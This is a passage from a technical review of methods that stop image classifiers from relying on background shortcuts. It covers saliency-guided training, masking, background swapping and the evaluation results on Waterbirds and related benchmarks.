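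Their Decoy MNIST test adds a grey square to a random corner of each handwritten digit. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network had 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. When training penalized reliance on the squares, the network matched the 96% accuracy it reached on digits without squares.

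The weight λ₁ is hard to choose, because a network that uses a shortcut scores better on a validation set that also contains it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about the same size. Setting it ten times too high or too low did little harm, but with a much larger weight the network did no better than guessing.

The method also has a version for users who don't know which pixels to penalise. It trains a network, penalises the pixels where that network's gradients were largest, and trains another. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already matched the accuracy on ordinary digits. This version produces a set of classifiers that use different evidence, and a person still has to decide which one uses the right evidence.

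### Masks from words

GALS, from Petryk and colleagues, uses CLIP's maps in place of hand-drawn masks. The prompts only have to name the general subject, such as a bird. CLIP finds the bird, and the classifier learns from the labels to tell landbirds from waterbirds.

The results below are for a ResNet-50, with standard deviations over ten runs where the paper gives them:

| Task | Score | Ordinary training (%) | GALS (%) |
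|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-95% | Worst group | 73.1 ± 2.2 | 76.5 ± 2.4 |
| Waterbirds-100% | Worst group | 34.3 ± 7.3 | 56.7 ± 3.9 |
| Waterbirds-100%, naming the background | Worst group | 72.9 | 80.2 |
| Apparent gender in photographs | Women labelled "woman" | 66.8 | 74.2 |
| Five kinds of red meat | All images | 67.4 ± 0.9 | 71.2 ± 0.8 |

The gain is largest on Waterbirds-100%, though GALS still misclassified over 40% of the worst group there. The same type of network reached 52.2% accuracy on that group at best with AIM's feature masks, so GALS did at least as well without a mask at test time.

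The third row is the best evidence that the penalty changes what the network uses. The training images and labels were the same as for the birds, but the prompts were phrases such as "a photo of a landscape", the penalty had a smaller weight, and the classifier was tested on recognising the background. Changing the prompts therefore pushed the classifier towards the background instead of the bird in the same images.

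In the photographs of people, the labels describe how the people looked to the caption writers. Accuracy on women rose by 7.4 points, while accuracy on men fell from 83.6% to 79.8%. The meat photographs have noisy training labels and distracting side dishes, but no known shortcut or separate groups.

Some of the success on Waterbirds may depend on favourable tuning. Petryk and colleagues chose the penalty's weight and the learning rates based on accuracy on validation images in which half of the birds of each type have the wrong background. Someone who does not know which shortcut their classifier uses would not have such images for tuning.

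GALS also depends on CLIP finding the object. In examples where CLIP's map missed the bird or the meat, the classifier's map missed it too. The method cannot help when the shortcut and the object share the same pixels. Petryk and colleagues give the example of judging a person's age when age is correlated with race.

*PARIC* (2025) replaces GALS's fixed maps with probabilistic ones. Its overall accuracy on Waterbirds-100% was about the same as GALS's (96.8% against 96.7%), and the standard deviation of landbird accuracy fell from 1.2 to 0.5 points. These accuracies are so much higher than those Petryk and colleagues reported that the two papers' figures are not comparable.

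### ALIGN and the harm done by poor masks

A general segmentation model such as Segment Anything (SAM) can also supply masks, but it produces them without information about the task. In the 2026 conference paper *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues show a case where the segmentation mostly covered some dogs' surroundings. They argue that poor masks can make a classifier worse, and propose ALIGN, which learns its masks along with the classifier.

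Their theoretical argument compares classifiers that use the whole image, the whole object, or only part of the object. When only the background changes, the output of a classifier that ignores the background changes less, which limits how much its error can rise. This also holds for a classifier that uses only part of the object, but its error on ordinary images is higher if the missing part helps to predict the label. A mask can therefore do harm by including background or by leaving out some of the object.

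The argument relies on a near-zero gradient in the background to guarantee that replacing the background hardly changes the output. That guarantee holds only if the gradient stays near zero for every image between the old background and the new one, but training checks the gradient only on the training images.

ALIGN alternates between two networks. While the classifier f is fixed, a small masking network learns a soft mask M that minimises

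(1 − [f_y(x ⊙ M) − f_y(x ⊙ (1 − M))])² + 10 · size of M + roughness of M

If the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 from the visible part and 0.3 from the hidden part, the difference is 0.6 and the first term is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. As in Dabkowski and Gal's objective, the best region is enough to identify the class, and hiding it removes the evidence for that class. The classifier then trains with the masking network fixed, using the labels and a penalty for any mismatch between its Grad-CAM map and M. An additional loss uses blended pairs of images from the same class and penalizes the classifier if their maps don't blend in the same way.

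As with Raghu and colleagues' masks, nothing in these losses favours the object over its background. If the classifier relies on the lake, the masking network can learn to mark the lake, and training the classifier to match that mask would reinforce the shortcut. The paper's tests don't show whether this happens, because neither of its two datasets has a planted shortcut. VLCS combines photographs from four collections that share five classes, and Terra Incognita has wildlife pictures from cameras at four locations.

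Hong and colleagues first tested the masks on finished classifiers by disturbing everything outside the mask with noise. On two of the VLCS collections, all five classifiers were more accurate with ALIGN's masks than with SAM's. This is unsurprising, since ALIGN's masking network was trained to preserve the class probability. A second experiment is more relevant because it used different masks as training targets. The figures are accuracies on new images from the same collection or location:

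| Images | No mask (%) | SAM's masks (%) | Brightness as the mask (%) | ALIGN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 85.6 | 85.5 | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| LabelMe | 80.3 | 77.7 | 78.8 | 80.2 |
| Caltech101 | 99.95 | 99.80 | 99.86 | 99.98 |
| SUN09 | 81.8 | 79.7 | 80.1 | 82.5 |
| Location 38 | 77.4 | 80.0 | 78.0 | 83.6 |
| Location 43 | 74.9 | 72.0 | 70.1 | 72.5 |
| Location 46 | 74.0 | 73.1 | 75.9 | 77.3 |
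| Location 100 | 88.4 | 89.1 | 89.5 | 90.5 |

SAM's masks lowered accuracy on six of the eight datasets. This supports the claim that poor masks do harm, although the paper describes SAM's masks as an improvement over no mask. ALIGN raised accuracy on six datasets. But a mask made from each pixel's brightness, which carries no information about the task, outperformed SAM on six datasets and equalled ALIGN on VOC2007. Mask quality may therefore explain only part of ALIGN's gains.

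Hong and colleagues also trained on one VLCS collection and tested on the other three. ALIGN was the best of five methods for eight of the twelve training and test pairs and worse than ordinary training for the other four. Average accuracy across the twelve pairs rose from 64.6% to 65.9%. Classifiers trained on LabelMe gained 5 to 7 points, while a classifier trained on SUN09 and tested on Caltech101 lost almost 8 points.

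### Moving the map to the edge of the image

The main objection to these methods is that a network can satisfy a penalty on its saliency map while still using the background. In many convolutional networks, a class's score is the average of its activation map, and the class probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose each map has one value for the centre of the image and one for the edge. The correct class's values are 4 and 0, and the wrong class's are 1 and 0, so the scores are 2 and 0.5. If training adds 6 to both maps at the edge, the scores become 5 and 3.5. The correct class still leads by 1.5, so the probabilities are unchanged, but its map is now highest at the edge.

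Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) did something similar in *Divisive Decisions*. They trained networks with a standard loss for matching human maps, but replaced the human maps with targets that marked the edges of the image. The three tasks were detecting abnormal chest X-rays, fake iris scans and computer-generated faces. In the published examples, most of the maps for the correct class moved to the edges, though the iris network's maps moved only partly. Piland and colleagues say the change did not harm performance, but they give no accuracy figures for these networks.

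Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, found that ImageNet classifiers lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when further training made their saliency maps misleading. Training to distort one kind of map also distorted others, so a second saliency method is not a reliable check. Grad-CAM was among the methods they fooled, even though it had passed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test.

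Piland and colleagues propose subtracting the wrong class's map from the correct class's. In the example above, the difference is 3 at the centre and 0 at the edge, both before and after the manipulation. For their misleading networks, the difference maps again highlighted plausible regions, such as the area around the eyes rather than the chin and hair.

The subtracted map had mixed results as a training target. Compared with the usual map of the correct class, it raised the AUC for generated faces from 0.602 to 0.651. It lowered the AUC from 0.866 to 0.857 for chest X-rays and from 0.786 to 0.770 for iris scans, where the standard deviation was over 0.09.

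A Grad-CAM map confined to the bird can mislead even if nobody has manipulated it, because by the last layer the positions covering the bird may also hold information about the lake. Input gradients avoid this problem because they trace back to the pixels. Petryk and colleagues tried applying their penalty to each, and validation accuracy on Waterbirds-95% was 87.3% with input gradients and 84.4% with Grad-CAM. The difference is consistent with this explanation, though it could have other causes.

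### Better maps without better accuracy

Better maps and better robustness also don't always occur together, even when researchers are trying to improve both. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) compared several ways of using masks during training. Ross and colleagues' loss and GradMask both penalise gradients outside the mask, with GradMask using the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside the mask and penalises any change in the network's internal features. The researchers also trained one network only on images with shuffled backgrounds, and another to make the features of shuffled and complete images indistinguishable.

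The first experiment used artificial pictures of one or two crosses, which the network had to count. A box in one of the bottom corners indicated the right answer in training and the wrong answer in the test. The ordinary network used the box and got a test AUC of 0. On these pictures, networks whose maps overlapped more with the crosses generally did better on the test, but the network trained only on shuffled backgrounds counted correctly even though its map still marked the box.

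The shortcuts in the X-ray tests were less clear-cut. For enlarged hearts, 90% of the healthy patients in the training data came from one hospital collection and 90% of the sick patients came from another. The test data swapped the two collections. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image. For pneumonia, the shortcut was the direction of the X-ray beam, and the masks were boxes around the affected areas. The table gives averages over ten runs. Overlap is the shared area of the mask and the gradient map divided by their combined area.

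| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled backgrounds only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Indistinguishable features | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' loss | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

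On pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while its overlap fell slightly. GradMask had the best overlap but did no better than guessing. On hearts, the network with the highest AUC had slightly less overlap than the ordinary network, though its results varied a lot between runs.

Viviano and colleagues suggest that filters learned inside the mask can also respond to similar features outside it, and that the mask itself may contain shortcuts. Shortcuts inside the mask are likely for pneumonia, because the beam's direction changes the appearance of the whole chest, including the lungs. The overlap scores for pneumonia were also so low that a clear pattern was unlikely to appear. Viviano and colleagues limit their conclusion to small medical datasets with large shifts.

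Training with masks could also reduce performance when there was no shift. When hospital and disease were unrelated, ActDiff's AUC for enlarged hearts was 0.63, compared with 0.93 for ordinary training and 0.94 for GradMask.

### Changing the background during training

One reply to the objection is to change the background and penalise the effect on the classifier's output. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, point out that a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to an image. Suppose the background is a number b, equal to 1 for water and −1 for land, and contributes tanh(10b) to the score for "waterbird". At both values the gradient is less than a ten-millionth, so a gradient penalty is practically zero, even though replacing water with land lowers the score by 2.

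They prove a version of this for a simple kind of regression. Setting the gradient to zero at the training points protects against larger changes only if the fitted function is very smooth, and forcing a network to be that smooth can cost accuracy. Their alternative adds a second classification loss for the worst background change within a limit κ:

loss = ℓ(x, y) + α · max over |ε| ≤ κ of ℓ(x + ε ⊙ (1 − m), y)

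The change ε affects only pixels outside the mask, and the network must still give the correct label. A few steps of gradient ascent find an approximate worst-case ε. A second version computes guaranteed limits on the network's output for all allowed changes, but works well only for small networks.

This method works less well when the background is large, because no search can cover all the ways to change thousands of pixels. Heo and colleagues illustrate the problem using random changes in a linear model. In their example, D irrelevant inputs all equal the label, and one relevant input equals the label plus noise with variance 1/K. The irrelevant inputs together then get a weight of D/(D + K). With K = 10, that is 0.5 for ten irrelevant inputs and 0.99 for a thousand. They therefore also combined the worst-case loss with Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty.

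| Training | Decoy digits: worst class (%) | Plant leaves: worst class (%) | Skin lesions: worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Worst-case changes | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Both | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

The decoy fills half of the image and can be on either side, so this test is harder than the original Decoy MNIST. Neither method alone came close to solving it. In the plant test, the classifier judges whether a leaf is healthy after its background has been replaced with a uniform colour. On this test, worst-case changes did slightly better without the gradient penalty than with it.

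In the skin-lesion images, where the shortcut is a coloured patch, the combined method raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 69.6%, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 70.4%. The worst-group score improved because the errors were spread more evenly, but a hospital might not accept more missed cancers in exchange for fewer false alarms.

On six classes of ImageNet photographs with known shortcuts, the gradient penalty lowered ordinary accuracy by 8.1 points, while the combined method lowered it by only 1.8. The network trained with the combined method was also relatively less sensitive to noise on the irrelevant regions. All of these experiments need a mask for each training image, so the labor involved depends on how many masks people have to draw and how carefully.

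### How few annotations suffice

In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) tested annotations that take less work to make, using boxes instead of outlines and marking only some of the images. They compared four penalties on two collections of photographs that often show several kinds of object. The first, the L1 loss, pushes the map to fill the whole box evenly. The second raises the map's values inside the box and ignores those outside. The third is a general form of Ross and colleagues' penalty, which lowers the values outside. The fourth, the Energy loss, rewards the map for having a larger share of its positive values inside the box. This share is the energy pointing score.

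The Energy loss gave the best trade-off between pointing score and accuracy, and the L1 loss gave the best overlap between map and box, so each did best on the score it most resembles. The Energy loss also has an advantage that doesn't depend on which score is used. A box around a bird contains some background, and the L1 loss pushes the map to cover that too, while the Energy loss allows the network to use any part of the box. When Rao and colleagues enlarged the boxes by up to 50%, results with the Energy loss hardly changed, while those with the L1 loss became markedly worse.

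Training with boxes on only 25 images, 1% of one training set, raised the maps' pointing score by up to 23 points and lowered the classification score by 0.3. Annotating 10% of the images worked about as well as annotating them all. On ordinary test images, improving localisation usually reduced accuracy somewhat.

Rao and colleagues then tested robustness on Waterbirds-100%, with boxes for a random 1% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 56.1% with the Energy loss and to 51.1% with L1. When the task was to classify the background, with the area outside the box as the target, the Energy loss raised worst-group accuracy from 56.6% to 62.8%. They used B-cos networks, whose maps show exactly how much each pixel contributes to the class score. Training therefore can't as easily change the map without changing the computation, so the result may not carry over fully to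 ordinary networks.

### When agreement with the mask predicts robustness

Petryk and colleagues measured both accuracy and agreement with the bird's outline for four ways of training. For agreement, they used the pointing game on maps from RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the output changes. GALS training did not use these maps. In the table, class weighting gives rarer classes more weight in the loss, and the Attention Branch Network learns a feature mask from the labels.

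| Training | 95%: worst group (%) | 95%: pointing game (%) | 100%: worst group (%) | 100%: pointing game (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.1 | 60.0 | 34.3 | 46.5 |
| Class weighting | 73.7 | 59.4 | 34.8 | 26.3 |
| Attention Branch Network | 65.0 | 51.7 | 41.6 | 26.0 |
| GALS | 76.5 | 69.4 | 56.7 | 59.3 |

On Waterbirds-95%, methods with higher pointing scores also tend to be more accurate. On Waterbirds-100%, class weighting lowered the pointing score by 20 points but barely changed accuracy. The Attention Branch Network had a far lower pointing score than ordinary training but was probably more accurate. An engineer choosing among these three methods by pointing score would have picked the least accurate one, though only by a margin within the variation between runs.

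Agreement was more informative in the Waterbirds experiment by Serianni and colleagues, where worst-group accuracy and the maps' overlap with the birds fell together. The networks had the same design and differed only in the strength of the shortcut. The shortcut and the bird were in separate parts of the image, and nobody had trained the maps to match an outline. Under these conditions, low agreement is a reasonable warning that a classifier will fail on new backgrounds.

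High agreement between a map and a mask is much weaker evidence of what a classifier uses once the map has been a training target, because a better map lowers the penalty whether or not the classifier has changed what it uses. The pneumonia results also show that a map can highlight the right organ when the shortcut lies within that organ too. A classifier trained this way needs to be tested on images with changed backgrounds, which people can make by editing photographs if none exist. GALS partly passes such a test, with a 22-point gain on Waterbirds-100%, and this evidence does not depend on inspecting its maps.

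## Making new training images by hiding or replacing regions

People who edit backgrounds to test a classifier can also train it on the edited images. A mask determines which part of each training image changes, and the classifier needs no mask at test time. One approach hides the region that a trained network relies on most, so the network has to use other evidence. Another keeps the object and gives it a new background. Both can go wrong if the mask selects the wrong region. Hiding the lake behind a waterbird removes a shortcut, but if the mask hides the bird instead, the result is a picture of a lake labeled "waterbird".

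### Hiding what the network relies on most

To make a network look for new evidence, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, hide the evidence it has already found. Their method needs only class labels:

1. Train a network on the original images as usual.
2. For each training image, compute a map with xGradCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, for the class the network considers most likely.
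3. Hide every position whose value is more than two standard deviations above the image's average.
4. Train the network for one more pass through the data, using the masked images and a low learning rate.

These settings are compromises. A threshold at the average, or one standard deviation above it, removed a large part of the image, while a threshold at three standard deviations removed very little. With a higher learning rate or more than one pass, the network lost useful features it had learned from whole images.

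A short proof shows that the final network is at least as complex as the first. It assumes that both networks fit the training data perfectly and that training always produces the simplest network that does. The final network was also a candidate in the first round, so the network produced in that round can be no more complex. The proof does not show that the extra features belong to the object.

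The first test was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In training, 99% of the low digits and 1% of the high ones had a small blue square in the corner, and the test images reversed this link. MaskTune did far better than both ordinary training and a control that hid a random area of each image, so the gain on this task depended on hiding the right region.

The task on CelebA was to recognise blond hair, and most blond people in the pictures are women. Worst-group accuracy was 78.0%, compared with 47.2% for ordinary training, but average accuracy was lower, at 91.3% compared with 95.6%.

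Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues corrected Waterbirds before using it, because some background scenes already contained other birds and some landbird species were labeled as waterbirds. On the corrected images, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%. They attribute the improvement over Sagawa and colleagues' 60% to the corrections, though baselines on the uncorrected images also vary widely with training settings. MaskTune raised worst-group accuracy to 86.4%, close to the 89.3% of group DRO, which needs group labels.

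The effect on ImageNet-9 was smaller. Accuracy rose from 89.8% to 91.1% on backgrounds of the same class and from 75.6% to 78.6% on random backgrounds, so the background gap shrank only from 14.2 to 12.5 points.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also multiply the two networks' probabilities and reject an image, leaving it unclassified, if the product is too low. If one network recognises cows by grass and the other by the animal, they should disagree about a cow on sand. When rejecting about 5% of CIFAR-10 images, the pair misclassified 6.5% of the rest, compared with 7.0% for the best earlier method.

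### Is the attended region the object?

MaskTune assumes that the region with the highest map values is the shortcut. In *Decompose-and-Compose*, Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) checked this by averaging xGradCAM values separately over the part of each image that defines the label and the part that only correlates with it. One of their datasets was Dominoes, where each picture combines a photograph of a car or truck with a handwritten 0 or 1. The vehicle determines the label, and the digit matches it 90% of the time.

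The ordinary network's map was stronger on the digit in Dominoes and on the bird in Waterbirds. Both tendencies were clearest in low-loss images, which the network classified confidently and correctly. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues conclude that a network attends to whichever part makes the label easier to predict across the whole dataset. In Waterbirds, every image contains a bird, but the background doesn't match the type of bird in 5% of the training images.

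This is a serious problem for a method that always hides the attended region. On Waterbirds, such a method would often hide the bird and then train the network to predict "waterbird" from the remaining water, which would strengthen the shortcut.

The reported accuracies don't follow this pattern. MaskTune improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, where its assumption supposedly fails. On Dominoes, where the assumption holds, its accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 72.8% for ordinary training. The paper does not explain this. The Waterbirds result may partly be because the comparison uses averages per pixel. If a bird fills 20% of the picture with an average value of 0.5 and the background has an average of 0.2, the background still holds more of the map's total (0.16 against 0.10). MaskTune also hides only the peaks of the map, so much of the bird may stay visible. And the ordinary network's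 worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 70.8%, so the network did not ignore the background even though its map was strongest on the bird.

### Cutting images apart and recombining them

Decompose-and-Compose (DaC) uses the map to divide an image into two parts without assuming which part is the object. Its adaptive masking hides the 20% of pixels with the lowest map values, then 40%, 60% and 80%, and measures the loss each time. The loss stays low while the hidden pixels are unimportant and rises sharply once they include the main evidence. If the losses are 0.02 for the full image and then 0.03, 0.04, 0.06 and 1.5, the curve bends at 60%, so the mask keeps the 40% of pixels with the highest map values. MaskTune sets its threshold from the map alone, without measuring how masking affects the network's output.

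DaC then combines pairs of low-loss images from different classes. For images x₁ and x₂ with masks m₁ and m₂, the new image is

m₁ ⊙ x₁ + (1 − m₁) ⊙ (1 − m₂) ⊙ x₂ + (1 − m₁) ⊙ m₂ ⊙ b

and it takes the label of x₁. The first term is the selected part of x₁, the second is the unselected part of x₂, and b is an average colour that fills the remaining gap. If x₁ is a waterbird on a lake and x₂ a landbird in a forest, the result is a waterbird in a forest, with a plain patch where the landbird was. Low-loss images mostly show the usual pairing of object and background, so combining two of them tends to produce the rare pairing. DaC retrains only the network's last layer, using the original and the combined images.

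The masks have to be inverted when the network attends to the shortcut, as on Dominoes. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues try both versions and keep the one with the higher worst-group accuracy on validation images. On the Waterbirds validation images, the original masks gave 88.4% and the inverted ones 22.6%. On Dominoes, the original masks gave 19.6% and the inverted ones 89.2%. The wrong version attaches the label to the background, which trains the network to rely on the shortcut.

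The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test images for a ResNet-50. DFR is the method that retrains the last layer on balanced images.

| Training | Waterbirds (%) | MetaShift (%) | Dominoes (%) | CelebA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.8 | 61.3 | 72.8 | 41.7 |
| MaskTune | 86.4 (corrected images) | 66.3 | 65.8 | 79.4 |
| DaC | 92.3 | 78.3 | 89.2 | 81.9 |
| DFR | 92.3 | 72.8 | 90.0 | 88.3 |

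DaC did about as well as DFR on Waterbirds and Dominoes, and better on MetaShift. It was weaker on CelebA, where the two parts are harder to separate. Inverting the masks there hardly changed the validation score, apparently because the map covers only some of the hair, so both parts contain hair.

DaC trains without group labels but needs them in the validation set to choose between the two versions of the mask. MaskTune uses no group labels, so DaC has an advantage in the table. People who know too little about the shortcut to label the validation set could not safely use DaC, because ordinary validation images might lead them to choose the wrong version.

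### Squares over salient and non-salient regions

Cutout is a common training method that adds copies of each image with a black square in a random place. *CAM-Guided Saliency Cutout and Image-Based Malware Classification* (Ebrahimi, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of random squares with squares over regions that an already trained ResNet-18 treated as important (high saliency) or unimportant (low saliency). The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100 validation images after training with four extra copies of each training image. Accuracy without cutout was 62.7%.

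| Share of image hidden | Random (%) | Low saliency (%) | High saliency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62.8 | 62.9 | 60.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 63.5 | 58.9 |
| 20% | 59.5 | 63.1 | 54.1 |
| 30% | 54.0 | 60.0 | 47.3 |

Hiding salient regions lowered accuracy at every size, probably because the square often covered the object while the label stayed the same. The best low-saliency setting gained 0.9 points, which is little more than the variation between the three runs. The advantage of low-saliency squares over random ones is much clearer, especially when the squares are large.

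None of this transferred to the study's main task, classifying malware using images generated from program files. Accuracy was 72.8% without cutout, and every kind of cutout lowered it. In these images, a cutout square hides part of the program rather than scenery, so even a low-saliency region may contain structure needed for classification.

The CIFAR-100 result shows that hiding salient regions hurts performance when those regions contain reliable evidence. It does not refute MaskTune, because the validation images had ordinary backgrounds, where relying on the most salient evidence usually works, and the networks trained on the masked images for 100 passes instead of MaskTune's one.

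### Removing the object or changing its background

If someone supplies a mask of the object, nobody has to guess which region is the shortcut. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, use such masks to make two new images from each original. The counterfactual image removes the object and fills the gap, so the original label y no longer applies. The factual image keeps the object and changes the background, so the label still applies. The loss is

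ℓ(original, y) + ℓ(factual, y) − log(1 − p_y(counterfactual))

where p_y is the probability the network gives to the original class. If it still answers "waterbird" with a probability of 0.9 after the bird has gone, the last term is 2.3. At a probability of 0.1, it is only 0.1.

For ImageNet-9, Chang and colleagues removed a whole rectangle around the object, because a hole with the object's exact outline would still reveal its class. The following results are for Waterbirds, with average accuracies rather than worst-group ones:

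| Training | Usual backgrounds (%) | Swapped backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4 | 76.1 |
| Gradient penalty | 98.4 | 77.6 |
| Object removed | 95.2 | 85.6 |
| Background replaced with noise | 98.4 | 80.7 |
| Both kinds of new image | 94.8 | 89.6 |
| Both, with gradient penalty | 94.8 | 90.6 |

Counterfactual images raised accuracy on swapped backgrounds more than factual ones did, but lowered it on the usual backgrounds. They helped only when the bird was replaced with a suitable fill. The 85.6% comes from using a generative model to paint a plausible background over the bird. When noise or shuffled pixels filled the hole, accuracy on swapped backgrounds fell to 73.2% and 71.7%, below ordinary training. The network may have learned that a noisy rectangle means "no bird", which lowers the training loss without reducing its use of the background.

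On ImageNet-9, using both kinds of image reduced the background gap from 19.5 to 13.3 points. The benefit was smaller on wildlife camera photographs, where the test used real new locations. The AUC there was 70.2 with ordinary training, 72.2 with the gradient penalty alone, and 72.3 with both kinds of new image. The best combination, counterfactual images with the penalty, reached 74.0.

Chang and colleagues also found that how closely a map matched the object was only weakly related to accuracy. On Waterbirds images with swapped backgrounds, a very strong gradient penalty gave the closest match in their main comparison, but accuracy was 72.4%, lower than with no penalty.

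### Automated Background Swapping

Chang and colleagues' method needs an object mask for every training image. In June 2026, Roder and Schweighofer introduced Automated Background Swapping (AutoBackSwap), which learns from a few hundred examples to produce the masks. For Waterbirds, one person marked the bird in 287 training images on a grid of 16 by 16 patches, which took a little over four hours. A small network, the detector, learned from these examples to find the bird in the remaining images.

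The detector gives each patch a probability of belonging to the bird, and Roder and Schweighofer apply two thresholds to this probability. They use a strict threshold to cut out the bird with little background attached, and a looser one to remove the bird from the scene. AOT-GAN, a generative model for filling gaps, then completes the scene. The looser threshold ensures that no feathers remain for AOT-GAN to extend into another bird.

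During training, the program rotates, resizes and moves a bird at random, then pastes it onto a background. To choose the background, it picks one of the two classes at random and takes a background from a picture in that class. Waterbirds therefore appear about equally often on backgrounds from waterbird and landbird pictures, and nobody has to label the backgrounds as water or land. The classifier trains on these composites with the ordinary loss.

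The next table compares worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. "Matching only" means the training set has no birds on the wrong background. AFR retrains the last layer with more weight on images the first network got wrong.

| Training | ResNet-50, full set (%) | ResNet-50, matching only (%) | Transformer, full set (%) | Transformer, matching only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9 | 33.4 | 63.1 | 21.4 |
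| AFR | 78.6 | 22.2 | 59.9 | 19.9 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 27.6 | 80.7 | 20.4 |
| DFR | 90.7 | 15.1 | 87.7 | 20.9 |
| Chang and colleagues' method | 85.7 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 45.5 |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0 | 92.2 | 90.8 | 89.8 |

With the full training set, AutoBackSwap is about two points ahead of DFR. The gap is much larger when every training bird has the matching background. Pasting can create the missing groups, which reweighting can't do. Roder and Schweighofer did not retune the settings for the transformers, which may explain some of the other methods' losses on those models.

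AIM and GALS also scored more than 35 points lower with a ResNet-50 on nearly the same task, when every training bird had the matching background. The experiments differ in their details, but the gap is too large for those differences alone to explain. The 287 hand-marked images show the detector which part of the picture is the bird, and AIM's labels could not provide that information.

Results on Waterbirds may overstate how well AutoBackSwap works, because the test images are also cut-out birds on pasted backgrounds. Two other datasets avoid this problem, since an image generator produced each picture as a whole. On Spurious Vehicles, which has four kinds of vehicle in four settings, worst-group accuracy rose from 9.5% to 87.2%. On Spawrious, which has four dog breeds, AutoBackSwap had the best result on nine of twelve scores among the methods trained for the task. But in the easiest version,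 its worst-group accuracy was no better than with ordinary training (88.9% against 89.1%). In the hardest, it reached 64.3%, while CLIP scored 79.9% without any training on the task. For both datasets, the detector's examples came from 400 masks made by a segmentation model, not from hand labelling.

Filling the gaps with the picture's average colour instead of AOT-GAN's output lowered accuracy on Waterbirds by only about two points. Marking too much as bird also did little harm, but marking only the patches completely inside the bird sharply reduced accuracy. Such masks miss parts of the bird, which can then remain in the scene and become evidence for the wrong class.

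### Masks from ready-made models

Many training sets no longer need even 287 hand-marked images. When Roder and Schweighofer gave the word "dog" to SAM 3, a recent segmentation model that accepts text prompts, it found a dog in more than 99.9% of the Spawrious training pictures. They note that training a detector is pointless if masks for the whole training set already exist. They object that SAM 3 is about 30 times larger than their detector, but it would have to process each training image only once. They also object that SAM 3 may fail on industrial or scientific images unlike those it was trained on.

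A general model such as SAM 3 can find the bird in an image, but a classifier still has to learn to tell landbirds from waterbirds. When Roder and Schweighofer used SAM 3 itself as the classifier on Waterbirds, by comparing the areas it marked for "landbird" and "waterbird", its worst-group accuracy was 38.0%.

The object can also be isolated at test time. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) uses OWLv2, a general object detector, to propose boxes without being given the class. It classifies each crop, multiplies the classifier's confidence in its answer by the detector's confidence that the crop shows an object, and chooses the crop with the highest product. With a ResNet-50 on the corrected Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy was 88.5% for whole images and 92.1% for crops. MaskTune's accuracy on these images was lower, at 86.4%, but it started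 from a weaker baseline and gained more.

Choosing the right object is harder when a picture contains several. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* tests two ways of choosing among the masks from a segmentation model. One picks the mask that yields the most confident predictions from a group of classifiers. The other picks the mask that gives the correct label the highest probability, which requires knowing that label. The researchers include the second only to measure how good the masks could be. It can overstate their quality, because with many masks, one may produce the right label by luck.

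A mask learned from labels alone has little advantage for removing backgrounds from training images if someone can name the object and a segmentation model can find it. The learned mask is still useful when nobody can say in advance which region matters, or when the region has no clear outline, as with some signs of disease in an X-ray. A segmentation mask also can't explain a classifier, because it is the same whether the classifier uses the bird or the lake.

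### When the background is useful

Removing the background also removes real evidence. When Bersch and colleagues placed ImageNet objects on black, white or noisy backgrounds, accuracy fell about 12 to 16 points below that on the original photographs, though some of that drop may come from the images looking unnatural. Backgrounds also narrow down the possible classes. When models classified scenes with the object removed, about a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes, out of 1,000, most similar to the correct one.

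Janouskova and colleagues measured the trade-off on several test sets, using a ConvNeXt network trained on whole ImageNet photographs. Their combined method keeps the prediction from the whole image unless the crop's weighted confidence is higher.

| Test images | Whole image (%) | Object crop (%) | Combined (%) | Central crop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4 | 82.2 | 83.4 | 82.9 |
| Hard ImageNet (strong link to background) | 81.3 | 76.4 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
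| ImageNet-A (misleading settings) | 10.4 | 30.0 | 25.6 | 13.8 |
| ObjectNet (unusual settings and angles) | 25.7 | 39.3 | 37.9 | 37.5 |

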